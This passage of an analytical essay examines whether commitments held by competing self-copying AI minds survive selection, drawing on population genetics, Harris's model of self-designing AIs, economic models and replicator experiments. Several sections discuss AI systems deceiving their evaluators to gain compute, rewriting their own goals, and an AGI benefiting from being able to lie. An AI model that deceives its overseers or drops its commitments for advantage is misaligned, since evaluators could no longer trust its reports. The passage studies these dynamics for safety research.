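The loss rates are illustrative, since nobody has a population of such minds to measure, but the pattern would hold for other numbers. Lowering the loss rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ makes the commitment last only about 700 generations longer, because minds that drop it still appear long before the descendants of the first one could have taken over. Lowering the rate further adds far more time, because most of the time then passes before any mind drops the commitment.

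Protection against changes of meaning therefore matters much more than protection against bit errors. The total risk is the sum of the separate risks, so it depends mostly on the largest. If learning removes the commitment from one copy in a million and bit errors remove it from one in a million billion, eliminating bit errors would reduce the total risk by one part in a billion. Error-correcting codes do not prevent changes that come from learning or redesign.

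The last row also shows how much faster a commitment disappears with selection than through drift alone. If dropping the commitment brought no advantage and one copy in a million lost it each generation, half the population would have lost it after about 690,000 generations. An advantage of 1 per cent cuts this to 920 generations.

The commitment is safer in a small population. With a thousand minds instead of a billion, and *u* still at 10⁻⁶, a successful dropper would appear only once in 50,000 generations. A growing population is less safe than the formula implies. If the population doubled every generation, about four in five new droppers would found lasting lines, because even an average mind would leave two copies. If some firms build minds without the commitment from the start, there is no wait for a dropper to appear.

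Other differences between minds could change the result for a while. When a beneficial mutation sweeps through a population that reproduces by copying, the rest of its carrier's genome spreads with it. If a keeper invented something that made its line grow 5 per cent faster, its descendants would spread, and the commitment with them, even if the commitment slowed growth by 1 per cent. Accurate copying would help the keepers, because a dropper might not appear among the inventor's descendants for a long time. But the commitment would benefit only until rivals copied the invention without it. An advantageous line can also begin to spread and then lose to a stronger one that arose elsewhere, as Desai and Fisher describe.

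### Selection and transmission

In the early 1970s, George Price published an equation that divides any change in a population's average into two parts. Let *z* be a measurable trait. For a commitment, *z* can be 1 for a keeper and 0 for a dropper, so that its average is the keepers' share of the population. Let *f* be a mind's fitness, here the factor by which its type multiplies in a generation, ⟨*f*⟩ the average fitness, and *z*′ the average trait among a mind's offspring. Then:

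change in average *z* = Cov(*f*/⟨*f*⟩, *z*) + average of (*z*′ − *z*)

The covariance, which is the selection term, is negative if minds with the trait tend to have below-average fitness. The transmission term is the average difference between offspring and their parents, weighted toward parents with more offspring.

Suppose half the copies in a population keep the commitment, keeping it reduces a copy's reproduction rate by 1 per cent, and one copy in a million loses it through faulty transmission. In the next generation, selection lowers the share of copies that keep the commitment by about 0.25 percentage points, while faulty transmission lowers it by about 0.00005. Faulty transmission has the larger effect only at the beginning, when fewer than about one in 10,000 copies lack the commitment.

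Exact copying sets the transmission term to zero, and backups and resets also change this term. None of them affects the selection term, which depends only on differences between parents.

The transmission term can also be positive. Suppose a fraction *v* of droppers' copies return to the commitment in each generation, perhaps through moral reflection. Selection and transmission then balance when the keepers' share is *v*/*s*. With a cost of 1 per cent and a return rate of 0.2 per cent, keepers would settle at a fifth of the population. If the return rate were at least as high as the cost, keepers would take over. Exact copying also prevents this recovery.

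Price's equation is an accounting rule for a single generation and does not predict later fitness. It leads to a stronger result if the trait *z* is fitness itself, copying is exact, and each type's fitness stays the same over time. Average fitness then rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. Because a variance is never negative, average fitness never falls, and it rises until the fittest of the original types have replaced the rest. This is a version of Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection".

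In living things, mutation works against this rise, because most mutations that affect fitness lower it. Exactly copied minds would have no such counterweight.

### Survival of the flattest

When copying is unreliable, the fastest replicator can lose. Biologists picture fitness as height on a landscape where similar genomes lie close together. A type on a tall, narrow peak multiplies quickly, but most of its mutant offspring are much less fit. A type on a lower, flatter hill multiplies more slowly, but its mutants do nearly as well as their parents. At high mutation rates, the slower type can win, which biologists call survival of the flattest.

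*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) describes an experiment with small self-copying programs. The researchers evolved 40 pairs of populations in identical conditions, except that one of each pair had four times the mutation rate. In 12 pairs, the main type from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the researchers made the two types in each of these 12 pairs compete, the slower type always won once the mutation rate was high enough.

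Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, found the same reversal in two populations of a virus that infects animals. They estimated that the average harmful mutation reduced fitness by about 44 per cent in the faster population and about 6 per cent in the slower one. The faster population won under ordinary conditions, but the slower one won when the researchers added enough of a chemical that causes mutations.

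Robustness to mutation is part of fitness, and at high mutation rates it can be the most important part. *Relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* therefore argues against treating survival of the flattest as the opposite of survival of the fittest.

For digital minds, safeguards against drift might therefore help a lineage grow faster overall, even if they slow its copying. Suppose a careful lineage multiplies 10 per cent more slowly than its rivals but ruins only 1 per cent of its copies in each generation, while its rivals ruin 15 per cent through hasty redesigns. The careful lineage produces 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 working copies for every 0.85 of theirs, so it outgrows them. But this advantage comes from avoiding broken copies, and a lineage that has dropped the costly commitment could use the same safeguards. The advantage also disappears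 as copying and redesign become reliable, and the type that multiplies fastest then wins again.

### Harris's tree of designs

Small mutations are a poor model for AI systems that design their own successors, because a successor might share very little with its parent. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, replaces mutation with a tree of possible programs. Each program has some probability of proposing each of its possible successors, which then propose their own, and the process never returns to an earlier program. Humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and Harris defines fitness as this amount.

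Fitness need not rise in this model. If each program can design only one successor, which is always less fit than its parent, the population can only move down this chain, and its fitness may fall towards zero. In a branching tree, a program could also do well at first but have descendants that do badly, or the reverse.

Harris therefore judges a program by its whole line of descent. Its lineage exponent is the long-run factor by which its descendants multiply per generation, if such a factor exists. It equals the geometric mean of the descendants' average fitness in each generation. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 1 and 4 has an exponent of 2, and one that stays at 2.2 will eventually outnumber it. A program's exponent cannot exceed that of its ancestors, because its descendants are also theirs. If every program in the tree has an exponent, any branch whose exponent falls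 below that of the original program eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

Two lineages can have the same exponent and still end differently. In one of Harris's examples, a lineage with constant fitness 1 competes with a lineage whose fitness is 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on. Both have an exponent of 1, but the second lineage's share still falls to zero. If a commitment caused the second lineage's lower fitness, it would reduce fitness by 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and these reductions add up without limit. If the reductions were instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the number of keepers relative to droppers would never fall by more than half. A commitment can therefore survive even if it lowers fitness in every generation, as long as the reductions shrink quickly enough.

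### How exact copying strengthens selection

Harris then adds two assumptions. The first is that no program the process can reach has a fitness above some limit *f*\*. The second, which he calls η-locking, is that every program has at least a fixed chance η of leaving a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces more locked copies. Under these assumptions, the population's average fitness approaches *f*\*, and almost all programs end up with a fitness close to it.

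The proof compares two groups. Suppose *f*\* is 2, η is 10 per cent, and the dividing level is 1.9, just below the limit. One group is all the locked copies with a fitness above 1.9, and the other is everything else. Some program with a fitness above 1.9 will eventually appear, since otherwise the limit would be lower. It leaves a locked copy, whose line multiplies by more than 1.9 in every later generation.

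The rest of the population grows more slowly than the locked group. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9. An unlocked program may have a fitness of up to 2, but at least a tenth of its offspring are locked copies that join the locked group, so it adds at most 1.8 programs to the rest. Nothing ever leaves the locked group. The ratio of the locked group to the rest therefore grows without limit, and nearly the whole population ends up in the locked group. The same argument works for any fitness threshold between 1.9 and 2, so average fitness must approach 2.

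Locked copies make this happen by preserving every gain permanently, so that selection can build on it. Without them, a lineage could find an excellent design and lose it in the next redesign. Harris also considers a weaker condition, under which every program has at least a chance η of producing a successor as fit as itself, though not necessarily a locked one. This guarantees only that the long-run geometric mean of fitness will be at least η times the limit, and average fitness may go up and down forever.

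Exact copying can therefore strengthen selection between lineages instead of stopping it. A locked keeper will honour its promise for ever. But if the process can reach a fitter design that has dropped the promise, that design will also leave locked copies, and they will take a growing share of the population from the locked keepers. Harris proves that locked copies of some kind eventually make up almost the whole population. The survivors could have very stable values, but they will have survived because of their fitness.

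The theorem determines how fit the surviving programs will be but not which values they will have, because programs with different values may be equally fit. It also gives no timetable, because the fittest designs may take any length of time to appear.

Harris applies the result to deception. He supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of its real ability and its success at misleading the people who evaluate it, and that programs pass on the two traits independently. Given bounded fitness and locked copies, the population moves towards the maximum of both. Honesty towards evaluators is then a costly commitment. If deception adds 1 per cent to a program's fitness, honest programs fall behind by about 1 per cent per generation, and deceivers would grow from one in a million to half the population in roughly 1,400 generations. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on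 objective tasks instead of by human judgement. Programs might still find ways to cheat on the tasks, but selection would no longer favour deceiving human evaluators in particular.

### What Harris's model leaves out

Because humans set fitness in the model, they could also use it to protect a commitment. If they gave the most computing power to programs that kept a promise, those programs would be the fittest type, and the theorem would predict that they prevail. But Harris describes humanity's choices with a single fitness function. If many owners allocated computing power by different rules, those whose rules made their own resources grow fastest would gradually control more of the total, and their preferences would come to dominate the function.

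Both of his added assumptions are also strong. The first is that every program can leave locked copies, including programs whose makers would rather replace them. The second is that fitness has an upper limit. Without one, the population need not concentrate on fit programs, because new designs can be so much fitter than everything before them that the older locked copies hardly count, while many of the new designs' own offspring have very low fitness. The tree also rules out merging two programs or reusing parts of older ones, although real designers borrow all the time.

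Harris's programs cannot communicate, form alliances or adjust their designs to what other programs and humans are doing. Each program's fitness is fixed, regardless of what else is in the population. Keepers therefore cannot refuse to trade with droppers or penalise them, and the same is true in the two-type calculations. A penalty would reduce the droppers' advantage, and if it were larger than *s*, the keepers' share would grow instead.

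## Must keeping a value cost anything in competition?

The calculations for keepers and droppers assume that *s*, the cost of a commitment, is greater than zero. If it were zero, droppers would have no advantage, and a faithfully copied value could last as long as its holders did. Some writers think a patient agent can bring the cost very close to zero. Others reply that keeping any value stable is itself costly. Another argument is that certain values give their holders a competitive advantage, which would make *s* negative for those values.

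### Grow now, spend later

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's 2013 essay *Why might the future be good* sets out the case for deferral, which means competing as hard as any rival now and using the gains to serve one's values later. If one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself, the first would be foolish to start making people happy while the second expanded unchecked. It would do better to gather resources just as fast, or join with others to stop its rival, and turn to happiness once its share was secure. If every agent defers, they all behave alike for the time being, so selection has no difference in behaviour to act on.

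Evolution has not worked this way so far, and Christiano offers two reasons. Animals rarely plan backwards from a distant goal, so the ones that multiply have drives that happen to lead to offspring. People plan better, but they cannot pass on their values reliably. To last, a charitable foundation has to hire new staff, who slowly pull it back towards the values of the population it recruits from. Digital minds that planned far ahead and copied themselves exactly would have neither problem.

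Selection would still favour patience, because patient investors end up with more of the wealth and people who care about the distant future put more effort into shaping it. Christiano expects the most influential people in a thousand years to be those who cared today about what happens then, and he expects preferences about one's own near future to die out.

Christiano finds this encouraging, because he thinks humanity's long-term preferences are close to the moral views people profess. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a reply to his essay, reaches the less hopeful conclusion that too many unknown factors will shape the future for anyone to say precisely how likely it is to be good.

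### What markets select for

Economists have a more exact version of the claim about patience. Lawrence Blume and David Easley, in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), asked which traders still have a share of consumption in the long run. They assumed that traders plan ahead optimally, that the total available for consumption stays within fixed limits, and that traders can insure against every possible event. In the simplest case, a trader's fate depends on a survival index:

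ln β − *d*

Here β is the weight the trader gives to next year relative to this year, and *d* measures how far its beliefs are from the true probabilities. If one trader's index is lower than another's, its consumption shrinks towards zero.

Suppose two traders have equally accurate beliefs, but one values consumption next year at 96 per cent of consumption this year and the other at 95 per cent. If each doubling of consumption brings them the same benefit, the less patient trader's consumption halves relative to the other's about every 66 years. False beliefs can also make a trader fall behind. A trader who thinks a fair coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time loses about 2 per cent per toss relative to one who knows the truth, so a creed that requires a false belief can ruin its holders even if they never give anything away.

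The index does not depend on what a trader spends on. A trader who spends on charity does as well as one who spends on yachts, provided they are equally patient and well informed. Both can keep spending forever, so this result is more favourable to values than Christiano's, in which spending has to wait for a final day. But it holds only because nobody in the model can seize what another trader owns, and it can fail if traders cannot insure against every event.

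### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano later named the general idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two sides of the board. An extra stone never hurts its owner. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place one stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if playing second. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have one. Hex cannot end in a draw, so the first player must have a winning strategy.

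Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals its makers did not intend) could use to gain long-run influence, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain about as much. He assumes this instead of proving it because competition for the future is not a symmetrical board game. The influence must be flexible, meaning that its holders can later use it for whatever they value. For competing digital minds, the equivalent assumption is that a mind that keeps a value can copy anything a mind that drops it does to grow.

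Christiano presents this as a premise for other arguments and accepts that it can fail. In the comments below the post, he worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. He also accepted that an AI might gain a one-time advantage by caring more than people do about the distant future. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of the universe's potential value.

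Dai's main objection was that an AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, and that people cannot steal a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that the user need not choose the strategy, and could instead tell the AI to acquire flexible influence and leave the user in control of it. This would help only if the AI could judge which resources mattered as well as its rivals could, and if the user's values did not rule out the best ways to get them.

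### How small does the cost have to be?

Deferral rarely removes the competitive disadvantage entirely, so it matters how much a small disadvantage adds up to before growth ends. Humanity now uses roughly 20 trillion watts. If a lineage could eventually capture all the starlight in 20 billion galaxies, at about 10³⁷ watts each, it would use 10³⁴ times as much energy as humanity does today. Growing that much takes about 113 doublings.

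If a lineage gives up a fraction *c* of its growth rate while an equal rival completes all 113 doublings, the lineage ends with 2^(−113*c*) times the rival's holdings:

| Share of growth rate given up | Final holdings relative to the rival's |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.46 |
| 5% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.0004 |

These figures are the same whether a doubling takes a month or a century. A lineage that gives up 1 per cent of its growth still ends with nearly a third of the two lineages' combined holdings. The investors who gave away a tenth of their profits each year, and so grew by 4.5 per cent instead of 5, would finish with less than a thousandth of their rivals' wealth. They could avoid nearly all of that loss by giving nothing away until growth ended.

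However, growth would not stay exponential throughout. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) points out that exponential colonisation is mathematically impossible because each entity takes up space. Capturing the Sun's entire output would take about 44 of the 113 doublings. By then, a lineage that gave up 10 per cent of its growth rate would hold about a twentieth as much as its rival. After that, how fast a civilisation can travel would matter more than how fast it can multiply.

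### Racing to the stars

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, considered this later stage in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). He imagines two neighbouring civilisations starting to colonise space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to create worthwhile lives, and the Locusts care only about expanding as quickly as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they too could expand at close to maximum speed. Nothing travels faster than light, so a civilisation already near that limit gains very little speed by using more resources. If the two sides split the accessible universe evenly and wasted none of it, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

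The Eudaimonians would have to match the Locusts' speed very closely, though. Suppose the two start 1,000 light-years apart, whoever reaches a star first keeps it, and ships can cross the other side's territory. If the Eudaimonians are 1 per cent slower, then ignoring the expansion of space, they get a sphere about 50,000 light-years in radius, roughly the radius of the Milky Way's disc. The Locusts get everything outside it. For the sphere's radius to reach 16 billion light-years, about as far as a civilisation leaving today could ever travel, the speeds would have to differ by less than about one part in 30 million.

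That might be achievable if the Eudaimonians behaved exactly like Locusts at the frontier. They could still create happy lives around stars they had settled long before, since those stars would no longer help the frontier advance. Deferral would then depend on place as well as time.

### Commitments that cannot wait

Deferral works for goals about final outcomes but not for rules about how to act in the meantime. A mind that has promised never to deceive anyone can't deceive its rivals for a million years and make up for it afterwards. A mind that has promised to protect people alive today can't wait to do so until it has finished settling the galaxies.

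Buhler (2023) considers whether concern about suffering is a disadvantage in competition. Agents that care most about preventing suffering are less willing to expand if expansion might cause it, so a race to colonise space would favour agents without that reason to hold back. Buhler argues that the concerned agents could only partly avoid this disadvantage by expanding first and dealing with suffering later, because conflict between expanding civilisations is an immediate risk and some agents might find suffering useful as a means to their ends.

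Even a lineage with a goal about the distant future needs a time when it can safely start spending on that goal. Shulman's race for unclaimed stars ends when none are left within reach, but the contest continues if neighbours can still take one another's stars. Suppose a lineage then spends 1 per cent of its resources on its values each year, and a rival that spends nothing on values gains 1 per cent a year in relative power as a result. The lineage's power relative to its rival's would halve about every 69 years, so deferring the spending would only have delayed the loss.

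The lineage could respond by deferring for longer, but if every later year is the same, it never acts on its values and behaves like a pure growth-maximiser forever. Its values might still count as locked in under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, since a powerful actor would still hold them, but nobody would be better off. The argument from deferral therefore depends on a defensive advantage, a state of technology in which holding resources is much easier than seizing them.

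A lineage could also choose to compete less. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Robin Hanson grants that someone may be content to achieve their present values with their present resources, but says they must then accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a declining share of future behaviour.

### The expense of checking successors

If deferral worked perfectly, an agent's values would not affect how well it competed. Deferral answers the simplest objection, that agents who love work will beat agents who love pleasure, because a pleasure-seeker with enough foresight and self-control can work just as hard and enjoy itself later. But this answer assumes the pleasure-seeker can ensure, without becoming less competitive, that its future self and successors will still want the same things.

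An agent that would welcome any powerful successor has to test whether a new design works, but not whether it shares the agent's exact values. It can therefore start using the design while a rival that wants to preserve its own values is still testing. This difference also matters when the agent itself might change. An agent that fears losing its values may avoid unfamiliar experiences, as some religious believers avoid books that might weaken their faith. It may also hesitate to send copies far away, though some colonies that later broke with their founding countries still spread much of those countries' language and customs.

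Even an agent that wants as many faithful descendants as possible may do best to tolerate some value drift. Suppose a lineage doubles each generation. Thorough checks would prevent all drift but cut the growth factor by 5 per cent, from 2 to 1.9. Without checks, 2 per cent of faithful members' successors would drift each generation, so the number of faithful members would grow by a factor of 1.96. After 100 generations, the unchecked lineage would have about 22 times as many faithful members as the checked one. But those faithful members would make up only 13 per cent of their lineage, and the other 87 per cent might become their rivals.

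There is also pressure towards stability, since minds that make successors like themselves have more descendants like themselves. Together, the two pressures would favour an intermediate level of stability. That level would probably be lower where large unclaimed resources reward speed, such as at the edge of settled space or just after the invention of a new type of mind, when careful checking is also hardest.

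The strongest reply is that checking could come to require very few resources. A mind that kept its goals separate could upgrade everything else, but current AI systems are not built this way, and a component labelled "goals" might not control what the mind pursues. Exact copying is a more promising way to reduce the effort, because a lineage can check one design thoroughly and then run a billion copies of it. Each copy would add almost nothing to the work of checking, although the tests would still delay the lineage relative to rivals that skipped them.

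In a comment on Christiano's 2013 essay, a reader asked why stable, far-sighted minds should be expected to compete successfully with short-sighted rivals whose values drift. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future seems weak in the long run, and could probably win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. The commenter then clarified that the stable minds people could build in time might be too inefficient to survive against other designs, even if they could survive as the world's only power. Christiano's point about short-sighted rivals does not settle this, because an agent can plan far ahead without caring exactly what its successors value.

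### Agents that gain by changing their own goals

In the cases so far, values changed because a mind drifted or failed to check its successors. A mind might also change its values on purpose. This sounds irrational, because an agent will judge a new goal by its current one. A machine that wants only paperclips will judge the goal of making thumbtacks by whether adopting it would lead to more paperclips, and normally it would not.

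Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that keeping a value can put a machine at a disadvantage when other agents can see what it wants. A utility function completely describes an agent's goals, and the strong orthogonality thesis says that almost any goals can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in any environment. They argue that an agent would usually change its goals only if it expected new goals to serve its old ones better, it cared how others treated it, and others could at least partly observe its goals.

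In one example, an AGI promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Alice foresees that the AGI will gain nothing by rewarding her once she has been nice, so she is not nice, and both end up worse off. If the AGI visibly rewrote itself to hate breaking such promises, Alice would trust it, and it would get more of what it originally wanted. Merely acting trustworthy would not work as well if Alice could read its goals.

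But honesty is not always an advantage in competition. Suppose an AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If attackers know that the AGI cannot lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, and they will treat its silence as a sign of weakness. They will destroy the castle when it is weak, which is half the time, and otherwise leave it alone. If they know that the AGI can lie, its words carry no information, and they raid the surrounding fields every time. When destruction is far worse than a raid, the AGI does better if attackers know it can lie.

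The pressure is greatest in what Miller and colleagues call a hyper-competitive environment. Many AGIs with the same technology compete for limited resources they need to survive. They do not coordinate to reduce competition, and any AGI slightly less competitive than its nearby peers dies. Let *p* be the share of an agent's utility function that it devotes to influencing other agents, for example by caring about its allies or hating blackmailers. If a higher *p* always brings more resources, an agent with a *p* of 50 per cent loses to one with 51 per cent, and *p* rises towards 100 per cent. The survivors might converge on nearly the same goals.

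Backups don't help here because the agent wants the change. If an owner restored the original, it would face the same incentives and make the same choice. Deferral also becomes harder when minds can read one another. If a lineage plans to cooperate until it is safe and then pursue a goal its neighbours dislike, they will probably act against it early.

But Miller and colleagues give several reasons why the original values might not vanish completely. An agent could add a rule to its new goals against any later change that would be bad by its original ones. The rule would keep it from being led step by step into opposing what it once wanted, though it might also make allies trust it less. Agents could also merge their goals, so that a paperclip-maker and a thumbtack-maker each came to value both. A paperclip-maker would then give up some of its concern for paperclips only because another agent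 had gained some. In their opening story, the AGI ends up giving paperclips only a small percentage of its concern, but it controls so much that it still devotes enormous resources to them.

Convergence is also not guaranteed. Aggressive agents may do well among passive ones but badly among one another, in which case a mixture persists. If the agents could enforce a ceiling on *p*, they could all keep more of their original goals, although each would be tempted to exceed it where only one neighbour could see.

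### Values that pay for themselves

In a December 2025 keynote, Beren Millidge, who traces human kindness and friendship to competition, described when he would expect competition to have the same effect on AI systems. Cooperation needs agents of roughly equal power, because a dictator doesn't need partners. Their interests must overlap enough for both sides to gain from a deal. They must also be able to communicate well, remember how others behaved, and meet again.

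In a standard game theory calculation, cooperation can be the better strategy when agents are likely to meet again. Suppose two agents score 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, while an agent that cheats a cooperator scores 5. In a single meeting, cheating always scores higher. Let *w* be the chance that they meet again after each round, and suppose an agent that has been cheated never cooperates with the cheat again. Lasting cooperation scores 3/(1 − *w*) on average, and cheating from the start scores 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation does at least as well whenever *w* is one half or more. Reputation extends this to strangers, because a cheat's next partner will also know that it cheated.

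Millidge's last condition is limited computing power. He regards a rule such as "do not steal" as a summary of what is usually in a person's interest, which people follow because they cannot work out the consequences of every theft. An AI that could do so might still cooperate, perhaps always, but it would have no values in the philosopher's sense, because it would keep recalculating the best time to defect.

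AI systems might fail other conditions. A very large gap in power would make cooperation less useful to the strongest, although he notes that the strongest party is not necessarily more powerful than all the others combined. Two AIs that each cared about a single product, such as paperclips or staplers, would have fewer opportunities to trade than people, who want many things. If AIs could read one another's thoughts perfectly, cheating might disappear, and so might the values that exist to prevent it. However, AIs would have better memories, longer time horizons and faster communication than people, all of which favour cooperation.

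Commenters on the published talk raise a serious objection. One distinguishes caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from behaving like a friend because it is useful. People drop useful habits as soon as they stop working, as when they put on high heels and have to walk differently. An AI that cooperates out of habit might likewise abandon its allies once circumstances change. Another commenter says that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world containing only corporations would be dead. Someone who appears to be Millidge concedes much of this, replying that competition can produce goodness but doesn't always do so, and that widespread cooperation might not involve humans or lead to the values we think of as good.

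Even if AIs come to value cooperation sincerely, competition may not preserve the values somebody tried to lock in, because it would support whatever values make an agent a good partner. Millidge suggests that a coalition grows by offering values that many minds can accept, and he cites liberalism, whose societies outcompeted most others in the 18th and 19th centuries. A narrow or peculiar creed would make recruitment harder. A promise to give a tenth of one's income to charity might attract partners by showing that its holder keeps promises, but a promise to spend the same amount on cathedrals could attract them equally well.

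A particular value could still last if others came to expect it. If every mind refused to deal with anyone who did not give to charity, giving would be advantageous, just as driving on the left is where everyone else does it. Many such conventions are possible, so whichever was established first might survive for a long time under fierce competition. Hanson doubts in *On Evolved Values* that this would be permanent, because the conditions for such an equilibrium may be hard to maintain over long periods, and the equilibrium itself might drift until it supported other values.

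## What has happened when replicators and AI systems were made to compete?

No experiment has yet tested long-run selection among autonomous digital minds with stable values. The closest evidence comes from experiments with simpler competitors, namely viral molecules, short computer programs and agents that run on today's language models. In several of these experiments, a trait that made its carriers less competitive disappeared. The details help explain why such traits disappeared there but survived elsewhere.

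A population can lose a trait through selection, which replaces the trait's holders, or through adaptation, in which the holders themselves give it up.

### A virus that no longer had to infect anything

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. It stores its genes in RNA, a molecule similar to DNA. Some of those genes are instructions for the virus's protein coat, and others help make replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) put the RNA in a test tube with ready-made replicase and the chemical building blocks for new RNA, so the RNA needed neither kind of gene and only had to multiply.

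After 20 minutes, the researchers moved a drop of the mixture into a fresh tube, and they repeated this until they had run 75 reactions. Each drop held less than a twelfth of the mixture, so a type of molecule had to multiply more than twelvefold in every round to keep up its numbers. They also shortened the rounds in stages from 20 minutes to 5, which favoured the molecules that finished copying first.

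The tubes stopped producing infectious RNA after the fourth transfer. By the ninth, the researchers could find no new molecules of the original size. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length and was producing new copies 15 times as fast as the original virus RNA. Most of this gain came from the shorter length, but the tube as a whole also built RNA 2.6 times as fast. According to the review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final molecule had lost all three of the virus's genes but kept the sequence that the replicase recognises.

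Losing genes did not disadvantage the shorter molecules in the tube, because the experimenters supplied what those genes had once provided. Outside the tube, the same molecules could not have made a virus. A commitment that has been useful only under certain conditions may be vulnerable in the same way. For example, honesty that wins customers while they check what they buy could become only a disadvantage once they stop checking.

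The result also depended on what the experimenters selected for. In a later series, they added a small amount of a chemical that partly blocks copying, and after 25 rounds the RNA had gained three mutations and some resistance to the chemical. The 1967 paper reports a single series, with no comparison line grown under gentler conditions. The variants in the 1967 experiment came from copying errors, which digital minds could largely avoid, so it is better evidence of how strongly selection can act on variants than of how often variants would appear among digital minds.

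### Programs that used a neighbour's copying code

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a virtual computer in which programs competed for processor time and memory. He started it with one program of 80 instructions, which measured its own length, reserved a block of memory and copied itself there. Once the memory was about 80 per cent full, the system began deleting programs, starting with those that were old or had made many errors. It also occasionally flipped a bit, so some copies differed from their parents.

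A single flipped bit produced a shorter program that took less computation to copy. The flip turned a label in the middle of the original program into the label that marked the end, so the altered program measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, leaving out the copying routine. Its offspring could not reproduce alone. But Tierra let programs run one another's code, though not overwrite it, so the short program could use the copying routine of any full-length program nearby. Ray called it a parasite. It did not harm its host directly but competed with it for space, and it had the advantage where the settings favoured small programs.

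The parasites could not take over completely, because they needed hosts. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach. Their attempts to reproduce caused errors, the system deleted the parasites, and the hosts recovered. When Ray switched off mutation and ran hosts and parasites together, their numbers rose and fell in cycles.

Hosts then evolved resistance. Ray put one parasite between two resistant hosts of the same 79-instruction type, and the parasite multiplied a little before dying out. Resistant hosts dominated some runs for long periods while new parasites kept appearing and failing. Eventually a 51-instruction parasite overcame the resistance of one such host. In other cases, hosts evolved that captured the parasites' processor time. When a parasite called such a host's copying routine, the routine never returned control, so the parasite's processor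 made copies of the host from then on.

These hosts drove the parasites to extinction, but the result was not stable either. The surviving programs were closely related, and some evolved into a 61-instruction type that could reproduce only by passing control back and forth with similar neighbours. A 27-instruction cheat then appeared between the cooperating programs and intercepted control as it passed.

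The copying routine lasted because even the programs that had dropped it needed others to keep it. A promise to give to charity lacks this protection, because a mind that drops the promise loses nothing when everyone else drops it too. Resistance also spread because each resistant host gained from it, without having to sacrifice anything for the others.

Tierra did not always favour shorter programs. Ray could set how a program's length affected the processor time it received. When the setting favoured neither long nor short programs, communities of programs with about 80 instructions persisted for a long time, then changed abruptly into communities of programs with 400 to 800. In one run that favoured large programs, they grew beyond 23,000 instructions. Parasites could also preserve variety. When Ray ran 20 types of host without parasites, only the eight smallest were left after 30 million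 instructions had been executed. When he repeated the run with a parasite added, 16 types remained after 35 million, including the parasite.

Like Mills and colleagues, Ray relied on errors to produce the first variants, and he designed Tierra's programming language so that altered programs would often still work. Evolution could soon continue with the mutation rate at zero, because parasites copied inexactly and moved pieces of code from one program to another. Exact copying of digital minds may therefore prevent less variation than it seems to if those minds can run or borrow parts of one another.

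### Agents that went bankrupt

Vallinder and Hughes began the current line of experiments on language models in 2024. Their agents played a donation game for ten generations. Each time, the higher-scoring half survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those running GPT-4o. But selection might not have caused these changes, because each model could have tended to rewrite strategies in one direction regardless of which agents survived.

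*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) added a comparison without selection. Each of its markets contained 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers, and earned 100 units for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500 units. In the other, wrong answers carried no fine, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced. When an agent ran out of money, the researchers replaced it with a new one whose prompt was reworded from that of one of the five most profitable survivors.

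In both markets, about 37 per cent of answers were correct at the start. By the last round, accuracy averaged 94 per cent where agents paid for mistakes and 10 per cent where they paid for tokens. Agents usually got the sums right by writing out their working, which used tokens. At the start, an average agent in the token market spent 309 units to earn 100, so its initial 1,000 units lasted less than five rounds. Agents whose prompts discouraged this did better, and by the end one prompt read, "You are a silent calculator." In eight of the ten runs, every agent left in the token market had a prompt descended from that of a single founder.

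No individual agent adapted. Each kept the same prompt throughout and had no memory of earlier rounds and no information about the payment rule or its own results. The population lost accuracy only because careful agents went bankrupt and terse ones replaced them.

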